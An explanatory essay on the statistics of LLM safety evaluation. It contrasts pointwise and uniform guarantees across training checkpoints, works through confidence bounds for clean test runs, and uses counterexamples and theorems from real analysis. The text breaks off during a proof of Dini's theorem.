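# Uniform and pointwise safety guarantees for families of AI models and training checkpoints

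## What a test on fixed prompts claims, and for which models

Developers of large language models test them for unsafe behaviour before release. In a common test, an evaluator gives the model a list of prompts, a reviewer or an automatic classifier judges each response, and the developer publishes the share judged harmless. That share describes only one model's responses to one list of prompts. Most readers also want to know how the model behaves on untested prompts, and whether a slightly different copy of it would have done as well.

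Mathematicians use the words *pointwise* and *uniform* to describe how far such a conclusion reaches. A pointwise bound holds at each input, but its terms may change from one input to the next. A uniform bound holds on the same terms for every input and every model it covers. Good mathematicians have confused the two. In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published an argument that when infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, their sum must be continuous. Five years later, Niels Henrik Abel produced what looked like counterexamples. In modern language, Cauchy's result needs uniform convergence, not just pointwise convergence.

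Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% (±0.16 points) of harmful requests, which spanned 16 policy areas and seven languages. Testers used the programming interface with no extra instructions. On harmful child-safety requests the figure was 100.00%, with no margin of error. Anthropic also saves copies of a model at various points in training, generally checks several of them for catastrophic risks, and reports results from the final copy unless it specifies otherwise. The 100.00% figure therefore describes only one of several closely related models, tested on a finite list of prompts.

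An evaluator with results like these might write, "None of our checkpoints gave an unsafe response to any test prompt, so this training run produces safe models." Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the terms cover.

### The terms of the claim

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training (Anthropic calls it a "snapshot"). A *model family* is any set of models that a single claim covers, such as the checkpoints of a training run, retrainings with new random seeds, fine-tuned variants, or successive versions. A *probe set* is a fixed list of test prompts that the evaluator gives to every model in the family.

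Language models usually sample each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a distribution they compute, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The *unsafe probability* is the chance that a given model responds unsafely to a given input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a fixed model, prompt and maximum response length. A judge labels every possible response 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful, and the unsafe probability is the chance of drawing a response labeled 1. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, so "unsafe" always means unsafe according to some judge. Below, p(t, x) denotes the unsafe probability of checkpoint t at input x.

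*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) expresses the same quantity more tangibly, as the number of responses drawn from a prompt until one is unsafe. If the draws are independent and the unsafe probability is 0.1%, it takes 1,000 responses on average to get an unsafe one.

"A given model" has to include its settings, such as temperature and system prompt. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt, they saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0, where temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. Claude Opus 5's overall harmless rate was 98.54% on Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions in every conversation, compared with 96.34% without those instructions. A claim about the parameters alone, with the settings left open, covers a larger family of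 models than the evaluator tested.

The *failure rate* of a model is its unsafe probability averaged over a stated distribution of inputs, D. R(t) denotes the failure rate of checkpoint t. D must be stated because the same model can have a tiny failure rate on homework questions and a large one on requests from people trying to break it. Because R(t) is an average, it doesn't show how failures are spread across inputs. A failure rate of 0.3% could come from a model that fails three times in a thousand on every input, or from one that fails every time on 0.3% of inputs and never on the rest.

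The evaluator does not observe R(t) directly, but computes a bound on it from a sample. The *confidence level* describes how reliable that procedure is. At 95% confidence, if many evaluators repeated the procedure with fresh prompts and fresh responses, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. Any one evaluator's bound is either true or false, and the 95% does not measure how safe the model is.

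### Two ways to stretch a result

Suppose somebody knew the unsafe probabilities exactly for three checkpoints and three prompts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | A prompt outside the probe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 4% | 0.5% | 20% | unknown |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 9% | unknown |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | unknown |
| A later checkpoint, untested | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

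Moving right extends the claim to more inputs, and moving down extends it to more models. Each move needs different evidence. Testing checkpoint 3 on a thousand more prompts fills in its row but adds nothing to the bottom row. The evaluator's sentence about the training run extends the claim to both more inputs and more models.

Now set a threshold of 1% and ask when each prompt becomes safe. Prompt B is below the threshold from the first checkpoint, prompt A from the second, prompt C only from the third. Let the training run go on indefinitely, with inputs of every kind, and there are two statements one could make about it. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", they read:

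- *Pointwise:* for each input there is a checkpoint after which it is safe. In symbols, ∀x ∃T ∀t ≥ T: p(t, x) ≤ 1%.
- *Uniform:* there is one checkpoint after which every input is safe. In symbols, ∃T ∀x ∀t ≥ T: p(t, x) ≤ 1%.

The two statements use the same symbols in a different order. In the pointwise statement T comes after x, so it may depend on x, and a harder input may need a later checkpoint. In the uniform statement T comes before x, so the same T must work for every input. The uniform statement implies the pointwise one, but the reverse inference is a fallacy, like concluding from "every lock has a key" that some key opens every lock. The difference doesn't matter for the three prompts in the table, because checkpoint 3 is late enough for all of them. It can matter for the column of unknowns, where some input may need a checkpoint later than any the developer saved.

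If an evaluator has established that p(t, x) ≤ 1% for every input and every model in the family, with the same 1% throughout, the bound is already uniform. The order of two "for every" clauses matters only when a "there is" sits between them. Pointwise and uniform guarantees therefore differ only when the constant (or the starting checkpoint) varies with the input, or when the evaluator knows the bound only for the inputs in the probe set but claims it for every input.

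Saying that a family's unsafe probabilities are "uniformly bounded" is uninformative, because no probability exceeds 1. It is more useful to ask whether one checkpoint brings the unsafe probability of every input below a threshold, such as 1%, and whether these probabilities fall towards zero together or some inputs take longer and longer.

Other measures of harm can be unbounded. For example, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a safe response, it is about 0.7 when the probability of an unsafe response is 50% and about 6.9 when it is 99.9%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%. Every model can then have a finite loss at every input even though no single number caps them all. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) restricts its formal guarantees to bounded measures for this kind of reason, and clips unbounded ones so that any value above a chosen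 limit counts as the limit. Clipping allows the statistical methods to apply, but it also changes the claim, because a guarantee about a loss clipped at 10 does not cover how far above 10 the worst cases went.

### Confidence for each model, or for all of them

The order of words matters again when the evaluator computes the bounds from samples. Let U(t) be the evaluator's upper bound on the failure rate of checkpoint t.

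- *Per-model bound:* for each model, with 95% confidence, the bound is true. In symbols, ∀t: P[R(t) ≤ U(t)] ≥ 95%.
- *Simultaneous bound:* with 95% confidence, the bounds for all models are true together. In symbols, P[∀t: R(t) ≤ U(t)] ≥ 95%.

The probability P refers to the luck of the draw in prompts and responses. A per-model bound allows each checkpoint its own 5% chance of error. Over 40 checkpoints that permits two false bounds on average, and the confidence that the whole list is right can be far below 95%. An evaluator who says "we tested 40 checkpoints at 95% confidence" has left open which of the two statements is meant, and the reader will probably assume the stronger. (The union bound, which adds up the separate chances of error, turns per-model bounds into a simultaneous one at some cost in tightness.)

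"All models" here means all models in the family that the evaluator named. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026), which studies learned exploration methods, not safety, carefully limits the scope of its guarantee. Its procedure tests each frozen checkpoint separately and divides a total allowance for error among them. The resulting guarantee holds simultaneously for all checkpoints that passed. It does not cover checkpoints that never passed, and it does not imply that every checkpoint after the first to pass is correct. A simultaneous bound over tested checkpoints therefore does not establish that there is one checkpoint after which every input is safe.

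### Forty checkpoints and a thousand prompts

Suppose a developer has 40 saved checkpoints of one training run. An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts independently at random from a stated distribution D, gives every checkpoint the same 1,000 prompts, collects one response per prompt from each checkpoint, and has a judge label the responses. The confidence level is 95%.

An evaluator chooses one checkpoint, such as the final one, before seeing any results, and that checkpoint gives no unsafe responses to the test prompts. How high could its failure rate R still be?

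Look at one trial first. The evaluator draws a prompt from D and then a response from the model. The chance that the trial ends badly is the unsafe probability averaged over D, which is R by definition. It makes no difference whether the risk is spread thinly over all prompts or packed into a few of them. Since the trials are independent, the chance that all 1,000 end well is (1 − R) multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

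P(no failures) = (1 − R)^1000

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.004% |

A model that fails once in a thousand inputs passes the test with a perfect score more than a third of the time. A model that fails once in a hundred almost never does. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run becomes a 5% event. Setting (1 − U)^1000 = 0.05 and solving gives

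U = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.299%

or about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher than this, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing what she saw. Statisticians know the shortcut as the rule of three: after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

The clean test is compatible with an unsafe response rate of nearly 0.3%. If a deployed model received a million inputs a day from D, that rate would mean nearly 3,000 unsafe responses daily.

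Other versions of the formula give slightly different numbers. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for proportions. It splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit, and with no failures in 1,000 trials its upper limit is 0.37%. An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can assign the whole 5% to that limit and get 0.3%.

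A more important difference is that they apply the formula to many responses to one fixed prompt, which bounds the unsafe probability at that prompt. The evaluator with 1,000 different prompts and one response to each bounds the failure rate over D, but learns very little about any particular prompt. By the formula with n = 1, one clean response still allows an unsafe probability of up to 95% at that prompt. Lowering the bound to 0.3% at every one of the 1,000 prompts, with 95% confidence for each, would take 1,000 responses per prompt, or a million in total, for a single checkpoint.

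### What random sampling buys

The derivation requires each prompt to be drawn at random from D, so that its chance of failure is R, and independently of the others, so that these chances can be multiplied. *Provably Safe Model Updates* relies on the same requirement for its statistical argument and notes that this rules out choosing test points by a heuristic.

Many real probe sets are hand-picked, though, often by specialists who choose prompts because they look dangerous. A clean run on such a list still gives an upper bound on a, the average unsafe probability over the 1,000 listed prompts. The chance of a clean run is the product of the 1,000 separate chances of a safe response, which is at most (1 − a)^1000 by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. So the evaluator can say, with the same 95% confidence, that a is at most 0.3%. This bound covers only the listed prompts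 and doesn't carry over to D. She may have good reasons to think her prompts are harder than ordinary ones, and a clean result on hard prompts is reassuring, but that reassurance depends on her judgement about difficulty.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

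An interval can depend on an untested assumption to describe a wider population. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, computes its 95% intervals by resampling 225 test scenarios 2,000 times, and explicitly assumes that these scenarios are a representative sample of a broader domain. Resampling the same 225 scenarios can't check that assumption. The benchmark also distinguishes three sources of variation: which items are in the test, what the model happens to answer on a given run, and how the evaluator words the prompts or scores the answers. For the 1,000 random prompts, the 0.3% figure accounts for the first two together, since each trial uses a fresh prompt and a fresh response. It accounts for wording only as far as D contains varied wordings, and it does not account for a judge who mislabels responses.

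Independence can fail even when the prompts do resemble D. Test writers often produce variants of one idea, and a model that handles one variant safely will tend to handle the others safely too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds, on two popular benchmarks, that standard errors that allow for such groups of related questions can be more than three times as large as those that ignore them. In the extreme case, if the 1,000 prompts in a clean run were 100 ideas in ten paraphrases each, and all ten paraphrases always succeeded or failed together, the evaluator would have only 100 independent trials. Her bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is about ten times the bound from 1,000 independent trials.

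## Why a bound at each input need not hold uniformly

Suppose an evaluator knew, without sampling error, that every possible input becomes safe at some point in training and stays safe. There might still be no single checkpoint that is safe on all of them. Heil (2011) calls the missing property "simultaneity" in *Three Types of Convergence*, part of a course text on analysis.

Four standard counterexamples show what can go wrong. In the first three, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and D picks them evenly, so the width of a region equals the share of inputs in it. The number can represent how easy the input is, with the hardest inputs near 0. The training run continues forever, with checkpoints numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

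### A failure region that shrinks

Let checkpoint k be unsafe exactly on the inputs between 0 and 1/k:

p(k, x) = 1 if 0 < x < 1/k, and 0 otherwise.

Input 0.3 is unsafe at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, and safe from checkpoint 4 onward, because 1/4 is less than 0.3. Input 0.01 becomes safe at checkpoint 100, and input 0.0001 at checkpoint 10,000. The pointwise statement is true because every input eventually becomes safe and stays safe. The uniform statement is false because at every checkpoint T, the input 1/(2T) is still unsafe. The failure rate at checkpoint k is 1/k, which falls towards zero as k grows, while the worst-case unsafe probability stays at 100%.

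Any finite probe set of positive inputs has a smallest member. Once 1/k is at or below that member, every prompt in the set is safe, so the evaluator will never see another failure however long training continues. For example, a hand-picked set whose smallest member is 0.03 shows no failures from checkpoint 34 through checkpoint 40, the last one in the running example, even though checkpoint 40 still fails on 2.5% of inputs.

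A thousand random prompts would do much better, since about 25 of them would land in checkpoint 40's failure region. The 0.3% bound is also valid here. Every checkpoint up to number 334 has a failure rate above that bound, and each has less than a 5% chance of passing all thousand prompts. The bound applies to the average failure rate over prompts, which is falling across checkpoints.

But an evaluator who keeps reusing a random list also eventually stops finding failures. If the list's smallest member is 1/1,500, for example, she finds none from checkpoint 1,500 onward. If she instead drew 1,000 fresh prompts for each checkpoint from 2,000 to 3,999, she would find about 690 failures among the two million prompts.

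Tests on fresh prompts can also miss rare failures. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers failures that occupy a share ε of inputs. The chance that all n test queries miss them is at least 5/6 whenever nε is at most 1/6. With 1,000 prompts, this bound applies to any failure region smaller than 1 in 6,000 inputs, and therefore to every checkpoint here from number 6,000 on.

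In this example, the evaluator could notice that the failures cluster near 0, try 0.000001, and find one immediately. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* instead uses a random hash function to scatter the unsafe inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting one, even if the evaluator chooses it based on earlier answers. How much a clever search gains over random testing therefore depends on whether the failures form a pattern she can follow.

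The bound does not hold uniformly because the waiting times have no maximum. If no input were smaller than 0.001, checkpoint 1,000 would be late enough for all of them. The smoother formula p(k, x) = max(0, 1 − kx) also fails to give a uniform bound, so the abrupt jump from unsafe to safe is not the cause. With this formula, p still reaches zero at checkpoint 100 for input 0.01, but at every checkpoint, inputs close enough to 0 are almost certainly unsafe.

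Heil's version, which he calls "Shrinking Boxes", includes the endpoint 0. That input stays unsafe forever but adds nothing to the failure rate, because a single point has no width. So even a failure rate of exactly zero would not rule out an unsafe input in this idealised setting.

### Harm that grows as the region shrinks

Heil also mentions a variation in which the boxes get taller as they get narrower. Written as a loss, which unlike a probability can exceed 1, it is

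L(k, x) = k if 0 < x < 1/k, and 0 otherwise.

At input 0.3, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 at the first three checkpoints and 0 afterwards. At input 0.01, they rise to 99 at checkpoint 99 and are 0 from then on. The losses at each input x are therefore bounded by 1/x, but no single bound holds for all inputs, because the maximum loss at checkpoint k is k. The average loss is still 1 at every checkpoint, because the loss at checkpoint k equals k on an interval of width 1/k and 0 elsewhere.

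So the loss at every input ends up at zero, but the average loss stays the same. The table also shows the probability that 1,000 random prompts all miss the harmful region.

| Checkpoint | Share of inputs with harm | Loss on those inputs | True average loss | Chance that 1,000 prompts all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 90% |
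| 100,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 | 99% |

At checkpoint 10,000, nine out of ten probe sets would have an average loss of 0. The rest would average at least 10, because a single hit adds 10,000/1,000 to the average. No probe set of this size would average close to the expected loss of 1. When a probe set has no hits, the usual error bar doesn't help, because all 1,000 losses are equal and an interval computed from their spread has zero width.

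This example violates the assumption that one cap on the loss holds for all checkpoints. If the evaluator imposed a cap by clipping losses above 10 to 10, the average loss at checkpoint k would be 10/k from checkpoint 10 onward. Her chart would show steady improvement even though the true average loss is constant.

A textbook family of functions gives a similar example in which the losses do not vanish in the limit. For each cutoff a between 0 and 1, the loss is 1/x for inputs x above a and 0 for all other inputs. Each member of the family stays below 1/a, and no member exceeds 1/x at a given input x. But no single bound holds for the whole family, because a can be arbitrarily close to 0.

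Every member with a cutoff a below 0.02 gives the same results on a probe set whose smallest prompt is 0.02. The largest loss in those results is 50, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the worst case. Meanwhile, the true average loss, ln(1/a), keeps rising as a falls, from 3.9 at a = 0.02 to 6.9 at a = 0.001 and 13.8 at a = 0.000001.

### A failure region that moves

In the two constructions so far, the harm at a given input changes at most once, from present to absent or, in the textbook family, from absent to present. In the "typewriter" sequence, it can change many times, because a failure region moves across the inputs from left to right, then returns to the left edge at half the width and repeats the sweep.

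Checkpoint 1 fails everywhere. Checkpoint 2 fails on the left half and checkpoint 3 on the right half. Checkpoints 4 to 7 take one quarter each, 8 to 15 one eighth each, and so on. As a formula, if k lies between 2^m and 2^(m+1) − 1, then

p(k, x) = 1 if (k − 2^m)/2^m ≤ x < (k − 2^m + 1)/2^m, and 0 otherwise.

Checkpoints 512 to 1,023 make up one complete pass. Each fails on 1/512 of inputs, about 0.2%, and every input fails at exactly one of them. (Wkbj79 (2013), in *traveling hump sequence*, an entry on the mathematics site PlanetMath, uses intervals that include both ends, so that an input on a boundary can fail twice in a pass. Leaving out the right-hand end fixes this.)

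In the moving run, input 0.3 fails at checkpoints 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 41, 83, 166, 332, 665 and 1,331, and once in every later pass. No input is permanently safe, although the failure rate falls towards zero. Here is the same input in the shrinking run and the moving run.

| Checkpoint | Failure rate, shrinking region | Failure rate, moving region | Input 0.3, shrinking region | Input 0.3, moving region |
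|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% | safe | unsafe |
| 41 | 2.4% | 3.1% | safe | unsafe |
| 665 | 0.15% | 0.20% | safe | unsafe |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | safe | safe |
| 1,331 | 0.08% | 0.10% | safe | unsafe |

The two failure rates are never more than a factor of two apart, so a reader who saw only a chart of failure rates could hardly tell a run in which every input settles from one in which none does.

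Results for individual prompts do distinguish them. Suppose the developer saved 40 of the 512 checkpoints in that pass, and the evaluator tests all 40 on the same 1,000 random prompts. Each checkpoint fails on about two prompts on average, and about one checkpoint in seven fails on none. Because the failure regions don't overlap, about 78 different prompts cause a failure in at least one of the 40 checkpoints. If all 40 failed on the same 0.2% of inputs, that total would be about two. The evaluator can make this comparison with the data she already has if she kept the result for each prompt and not just the averages.

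The other 922 or so prompts each have 40 safe responses out of 40, but every one of them fails at some checkpoint the developer did not save. An evaluator who listed these prompts as "solved" would be wrong about all of them.

The developer's choice of which checkpoints to save also matters. Heil proves that a sequence of this general kind always contains a subsequence that converges at almost every input. In the typewriter run, checkpoints 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on form such a subsequence, because each comes first in its pass and fails only at the far left. A developer who saved only those checkpoints would have a record just like the shrinking run's, in which every positive input becomes safe and stays safe.

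The missing assumption is that an input stays safe once it becomes safe. A finite sum of failure rates would also prevent most of the problem, because almost every input would then fail only finitely many times. In the typewriter run, the rates add up to 1 in each pass and there are infinitely many passes, so their sum is infinite.

### Linear maps

A bound at each input can fail to hold uniformly even for functions as well-behaved as linear maps, where doubling the input doubles the output and adding two inputs adds their outputs. Chinese University of Hong Kong's *MATH4010 Tutorial Note 7* (2019) gives an example.

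An input is now an endless list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), of which only finitely many are nonzero. Its size is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The k-th map picks out the k-th entry and multiplies it by k:

T_k(x) = k · x_k.

For the input (3, −1, 0.5, 0, 0, …), the outputs are 3, −2, 1.5, and then zeros, so none is larger than 3 in size. More generally, if an input's last nonzero entry is in position N, no output is larger in size than N times the input's size. But N depends on the input. The input with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere has size 1, and the k-th map returns k for it, so the maps have no common bound over inputs of size 1.

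As a loose analogy, suppose each entry measures how strongly a prompt shows some feature, and model k exaggerates its response to feature k by a factor of k. Any one prompt has only finitely many features, so it can trigger an exaggerated response in only finitely many models.

If no list in a probe set goes past position 50, every map from the 51st onward returns exactly 0 on every probe. The evaluator sees only perfect results from these maps, even though the 1,000th turns some input of size 1 into an output of 1,000. If every input had only 50 entries, 50 probes, one for each position, would completely determine any linear map, because its output on any other input can be found by scaling and adding its outputs on the probes. No finite probe set can do this when the lists may be arbitrarily long.

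The assumption that fails is *completeness*, which roughly means that the set of inputs has no holes. Take the list 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4, … and cut it off after N entries. The cut list is a legitimate input, and its largest output is √N, which is 10 for N = 100 and 100 for N = 10,000. As N grows, the cut lists get as close as one likes to the full list, since the largest entry left out shrinks to zero. But the full list has infinitely many nonzero entries, so it isn't in the set. If it were, the k-th map would return √k for it, and the outputs at that one input would grow without limit. So the bound at each input survives only because the set leaves out the inputs that would break it. (On a complete space, the uniform boundedness principle excludes this kind of counterexample for continuous linear maps.)

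### Which of this could happen in a trained model

The four constructions show that a pointwise bound does not imply a uniform one. They are not evidence that any real training run behaves this way, and several of their components can't exist in a real run.

The most obvious assumption is that the training run is endless. If a run stops at checkpoint 40, and every input has become safe by then and stayed safe, then checkpoint 40 is safe on every input, so swapping the quantifiers is valid. But the evaluator knows that inputs have become safe and stayed safe only for her 1,000 prompts. If the shrinking example is cut off at 40 checkpoints, the premise is false, because the inputs below 1/40 never became safe.

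The assumption of infinitely many inputs is also an idealisation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Because that number is finite, if each of them eventually becomes safe and stays safe, then all of them are safe from some checkpoint onward. But that checkpoint may come far later than any the developer can afford to train. A yes-or-no theorem about infinite sets doesn't show how long the slowest inputs take to become safe, which is more useful to know in practice.

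The incomplete space of lists is specific to the mathematical setting, and so is exact linearity, since language models are not linear in their inputs. The shrinking and moving examples use unsafe probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 for convenience, but they work just as well if "safe" means an unsafe probability below 1% and "unsafe" means one above it.

A growing loss may or may not mean growing harm. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, a loss of 10 already means that the response is unsafe more than 99.99% of the time, so a user would not notice an increase to 100. But if the loss measures money or injuries, its growth could reflect real harm, because a more capable model might do more damage in the rare cases where it fails. An average over the probe set would miss this damage for the reason given in the table above.

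A shrinking failure region seems the easiest of the four to imagine in practice. For example, a developer might find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and fix each one in the next release. "We fixed every jailbreak we found" is a pointwise claim, and it can be true even if every release had a jailbreak. We can't tell from a list of old jailbreaks whether the remaining failures are getting rarer or just harder for this developer's testers to find.

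A failure rate that holds steady while the failing inputs change is more plausible than failures that move through the inputs in perfect order, reaching each one once per pass. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found something like this steady rate when they put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but even meaningless made-up words markedly shifted the models' predictions on a small fraction of questions, making some answers worse and others better. The affected questions were largely different from one model to the next.

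That is a good reason to distrust a stable average, but it is indirect evidence about checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as they changed the text around a question, whereas the typewriter example counts unsafe responses to a fixed prompt as the model changes. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) is closer in that it measures how much a 13-billion-parameter model's task performance varied over the last fifth of its training checkpoints, but it doesn't measure safety either.

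## When a bound at each input does become uniform

Each counterexample works only because some condition is missing, such as completeness or a cap on the loss. The checklist below gives six classical results in which adding certain conditions makes a pointwise bound uniform or nearly uniform. Each result starts by assuming either that every input has its own cap on the outputs of all the models, or that the unsafe probability at every input converges as training continues.

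| Result | What it needs besides the pointwise fact | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Banach–Steinhaus | Continuous linear maps on a complete space | One cap for all maps and all inputs of size 1 or less |
| Osgood | Continuous functions on a complete space | One cap on some ball of inputs |
| Equicontinuity | A shared limit on sensitivity, on a compact space | One cap, or one starting checkpoint, for all inputs |
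| Dini | Continuous functions that never rise, with a continuous limit, on a compact space | One starting checkpoint for all inputs |
| Egorov | A probability distribution over inputs | One starting checkpoint for all but a small share of inputs |
| Dominated convergence | A cap on the losses that has a finite average | An average loss that falls to the average of its limit |

### Linear maps on a complete space

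In 1927, Stefan Banach and Hugo Steinhaus published a theorem about families of continuous linear maps on a complete space, where inputs can be added and scaled like lists of numbers. Suppose that at each input, some number bounds the size of every map's output, and that this number may differ between inputs. Then a single number bounds the size of every map's output at all inputs of size 1 or less.

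The lecture notes *Linear Analysis* derive this from the Baire category theorem. A closed set is one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. By Baire's theorem, if a sequence of closed sets together cover a complete space, at least one of them contains a ball, meaning all the points within some distance of a centre. The argument has five steps.

1. For each whole number n, let E_n be the set of inputs at which no map's output exceeds n in size.
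2. Every input has its own cap, so every input belongs to some E_n. Together the sets fill the space.
3. Each E_n is closed. The maps are continuous, so a map that stays at or below n along a sequence of inputs can't jump above n at the limit.
4. By Baire's theorem, some E_n contains a ball. Call its centre z and its radius ε. On this ball, n caps every map.
5. Linearity extends the cap to all other inputs. If x has size 1 or less, then z + εx lies in the ball, and T(x) = [T(z + εx) − T(z)]/ε. Both outputs on the right are at most n in size, so T(x) is at most 2n/ε.

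For example, if no map exceeds 5 on some ball of radius 0.1, then none exceeds 100 on inputs of size 1. The proof shows that a cap exists, but it does not locate the ball or give a value for n. For 40 maps, we already know a cap exists because the largest of 40 finite numbers is finite, so the theorem is useful only for infinite families.

A language model fails at step 5. It is not linear, and nobody can add two prompts together or take half of one.

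### Continuous functions on a complete space

Steps 1 to 4 don't use linearity. On their own, they prove that if a family of continuous functions on a complete space has a cap at each input, it has a common cap on some ball. William Osgood published this theorem in 1897 for sequences of functions on an interval. Stein (1991), in *Some observations on local uniform boundedness principles*, gives "local uniform boundedness principle" as another name for it.

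*The uniform boundedness theorem* (Hanche-Olsen, 2005) proves the result without Baire's theorem, by constructing an input with no cap. Suppose no ball has a common cap. Then some function exceeds 1 somewhere, and by continuity it stays at or above 1 on a small ball around that point. That ball has no common cap either, so some function exceeds 2 inside it and stays at or above 2 on a smaller ball within the first. Repeating this gives nested balls that shrink to a single point, which exists because the space is complete. At that point the k-th function is at least k for every k, so the point has no cap. This contradicts the assumption that every input has one.

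A single bound may hold for all the functions on only part of the space. *Linear Analysis* gives a continuous version of the growing-harm example, in which the n-th function is a spike of height n and the spikes move toward 0. No single number bounds all the functions between 0 and 1, but one does between 0.1 and 1, because only the first few spikes are in that range.

The same argument works for waiting times, with E_n replaced by the set of inputs whose unsafe probability is at most 1% at every checkpoint from T onward. If the unsafe probability varies continuously with the input, and for every input it eventually stays at or below 1%, then a single T works for all inputs in some ball.

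Without continuity, a cap at each input need not give a common cap on any interval. Stein's example starts with a numbered list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. His n-th function is zero except at fractions that are larger than 1/n and come n-th or later on the list, where it equals the fraction's position on the list. The fraction in position 500 never gets a value above 500, and numbers that are not fractions always get 0, so every input has a cap that holds for all the functions. But every interval contains fractions from arbitrarily far down the list, so no single cap works for all the inputs in an interval. An evaluator who drew 1,000 numbers uniformly at random would almost surely draw no fractions and see only zeros.

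Whether a language model meets Osgood's conditions depends on what counts as an input. If the inputs are token strings, the distance between two of them can be defined as the smallest number of single-token edits that turns one into the other. Different strings are then at least 1 apart, so a ball of radius 1/2 contains exactly one string. Every function on such a space is continuous, and the space is complete, so the theorem applies. But the ball on which it guarantees a uniform bound may contain only one string, and the evaluator has already assumed a bound at each string.

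We can instead treat the inputs as embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Embeddings vary continuously, but the outcome of a test may not. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, that a classifier's label jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, although the scores behind the label change smoothly. Similarly, a language model at temperature 0 always picks the top-scoring token, so its unsafe probability at any input is 0 or 1 and can jump between them. At positive temperatures, with a maximum response length, the unsafe probability is a finite sum of products of token probabilities, so it varies continuously with the embeddings, as they do. Osgood's theorem then applies on any complete region of embedding space where every point has the assumed property,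 but the ball it yields may contain no embedding of an actual prompt.

### A shared limit on sensitivity

A family of functions is equicontinuous (strictly, *uniformly* equicontinuous) if, for every tolerance, there is a single distance such that moving any input by less than that distance changes no function's output by more than the tolerance. A common Lipschitz constant guarantees this. It is a number L such that moving any input by a distance h changes the output of every function in the family by at most L × h.

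The other condition is that the space is compact. Here, this means that it is complete and that, for any radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. Unlike an infinite line, a cube that includes its faces is compact.

Suppose every input's unsafe probability eventually stays at or below 0.9%, and inputs within some fixed distance of each other differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at every checkpoint. Finitely many balls with that distance as their radius cover the space. Each centre stays at or below 0.9% from some checkpoint onward, so all of them do from the latest of those checkpoints. Every other input is within the radius of a centre, so from then on its unsafe probability is below 1%. The same reasoning turns a separate cap for each input into one cap for all inputs.

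The smoothed version of the shrinking failure region, p(k, x) = max(0, 1 − kx), has no shared limit of this kind. Where p is positive, it falls at rate k as x increases, so at later checkpoints two inputs must be closer together to keep the difference in p below a fixed amount.

This result is the most useful of the six to an evaluator because the proof only needs information about a finite list of inputs. Any finite family of continuous functions on a compact space is equicontinuous, so 40 checkpoints meet this condition on a closed, bounded region of embedding space at positive temperature. But the evaluator also has to know the distance within which equicontinuity keeps each checkpoint's outputs close, because that distance determines how many inputs go on the list.

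### Inputs that only get safer

Ulisse Dini's theorem assumes that the unsafe probability at each input never rises from one checkpoint to the next, instead of assuming a shared limit on sensitivity. If the space is also compact, every p(k, ·) is continuous, and the probability at each input converges to a limit that is continuous in the input, then the convergence is uniform.

For the proof, choose a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and let U_k be the set of inputs at which checkpoint k is within that margin of the limit. Each U_k is open by continuity, meaning that it contains a small ball around each of its points. Every input belongs to some U_k, and because the input space is compact, finitely many of these sets cover it. The unsafe probability never rises from one checkpoint to the next, so each U_k contains all the earlier ones, and the last of the finitely many sets covers the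 whole space by itself.

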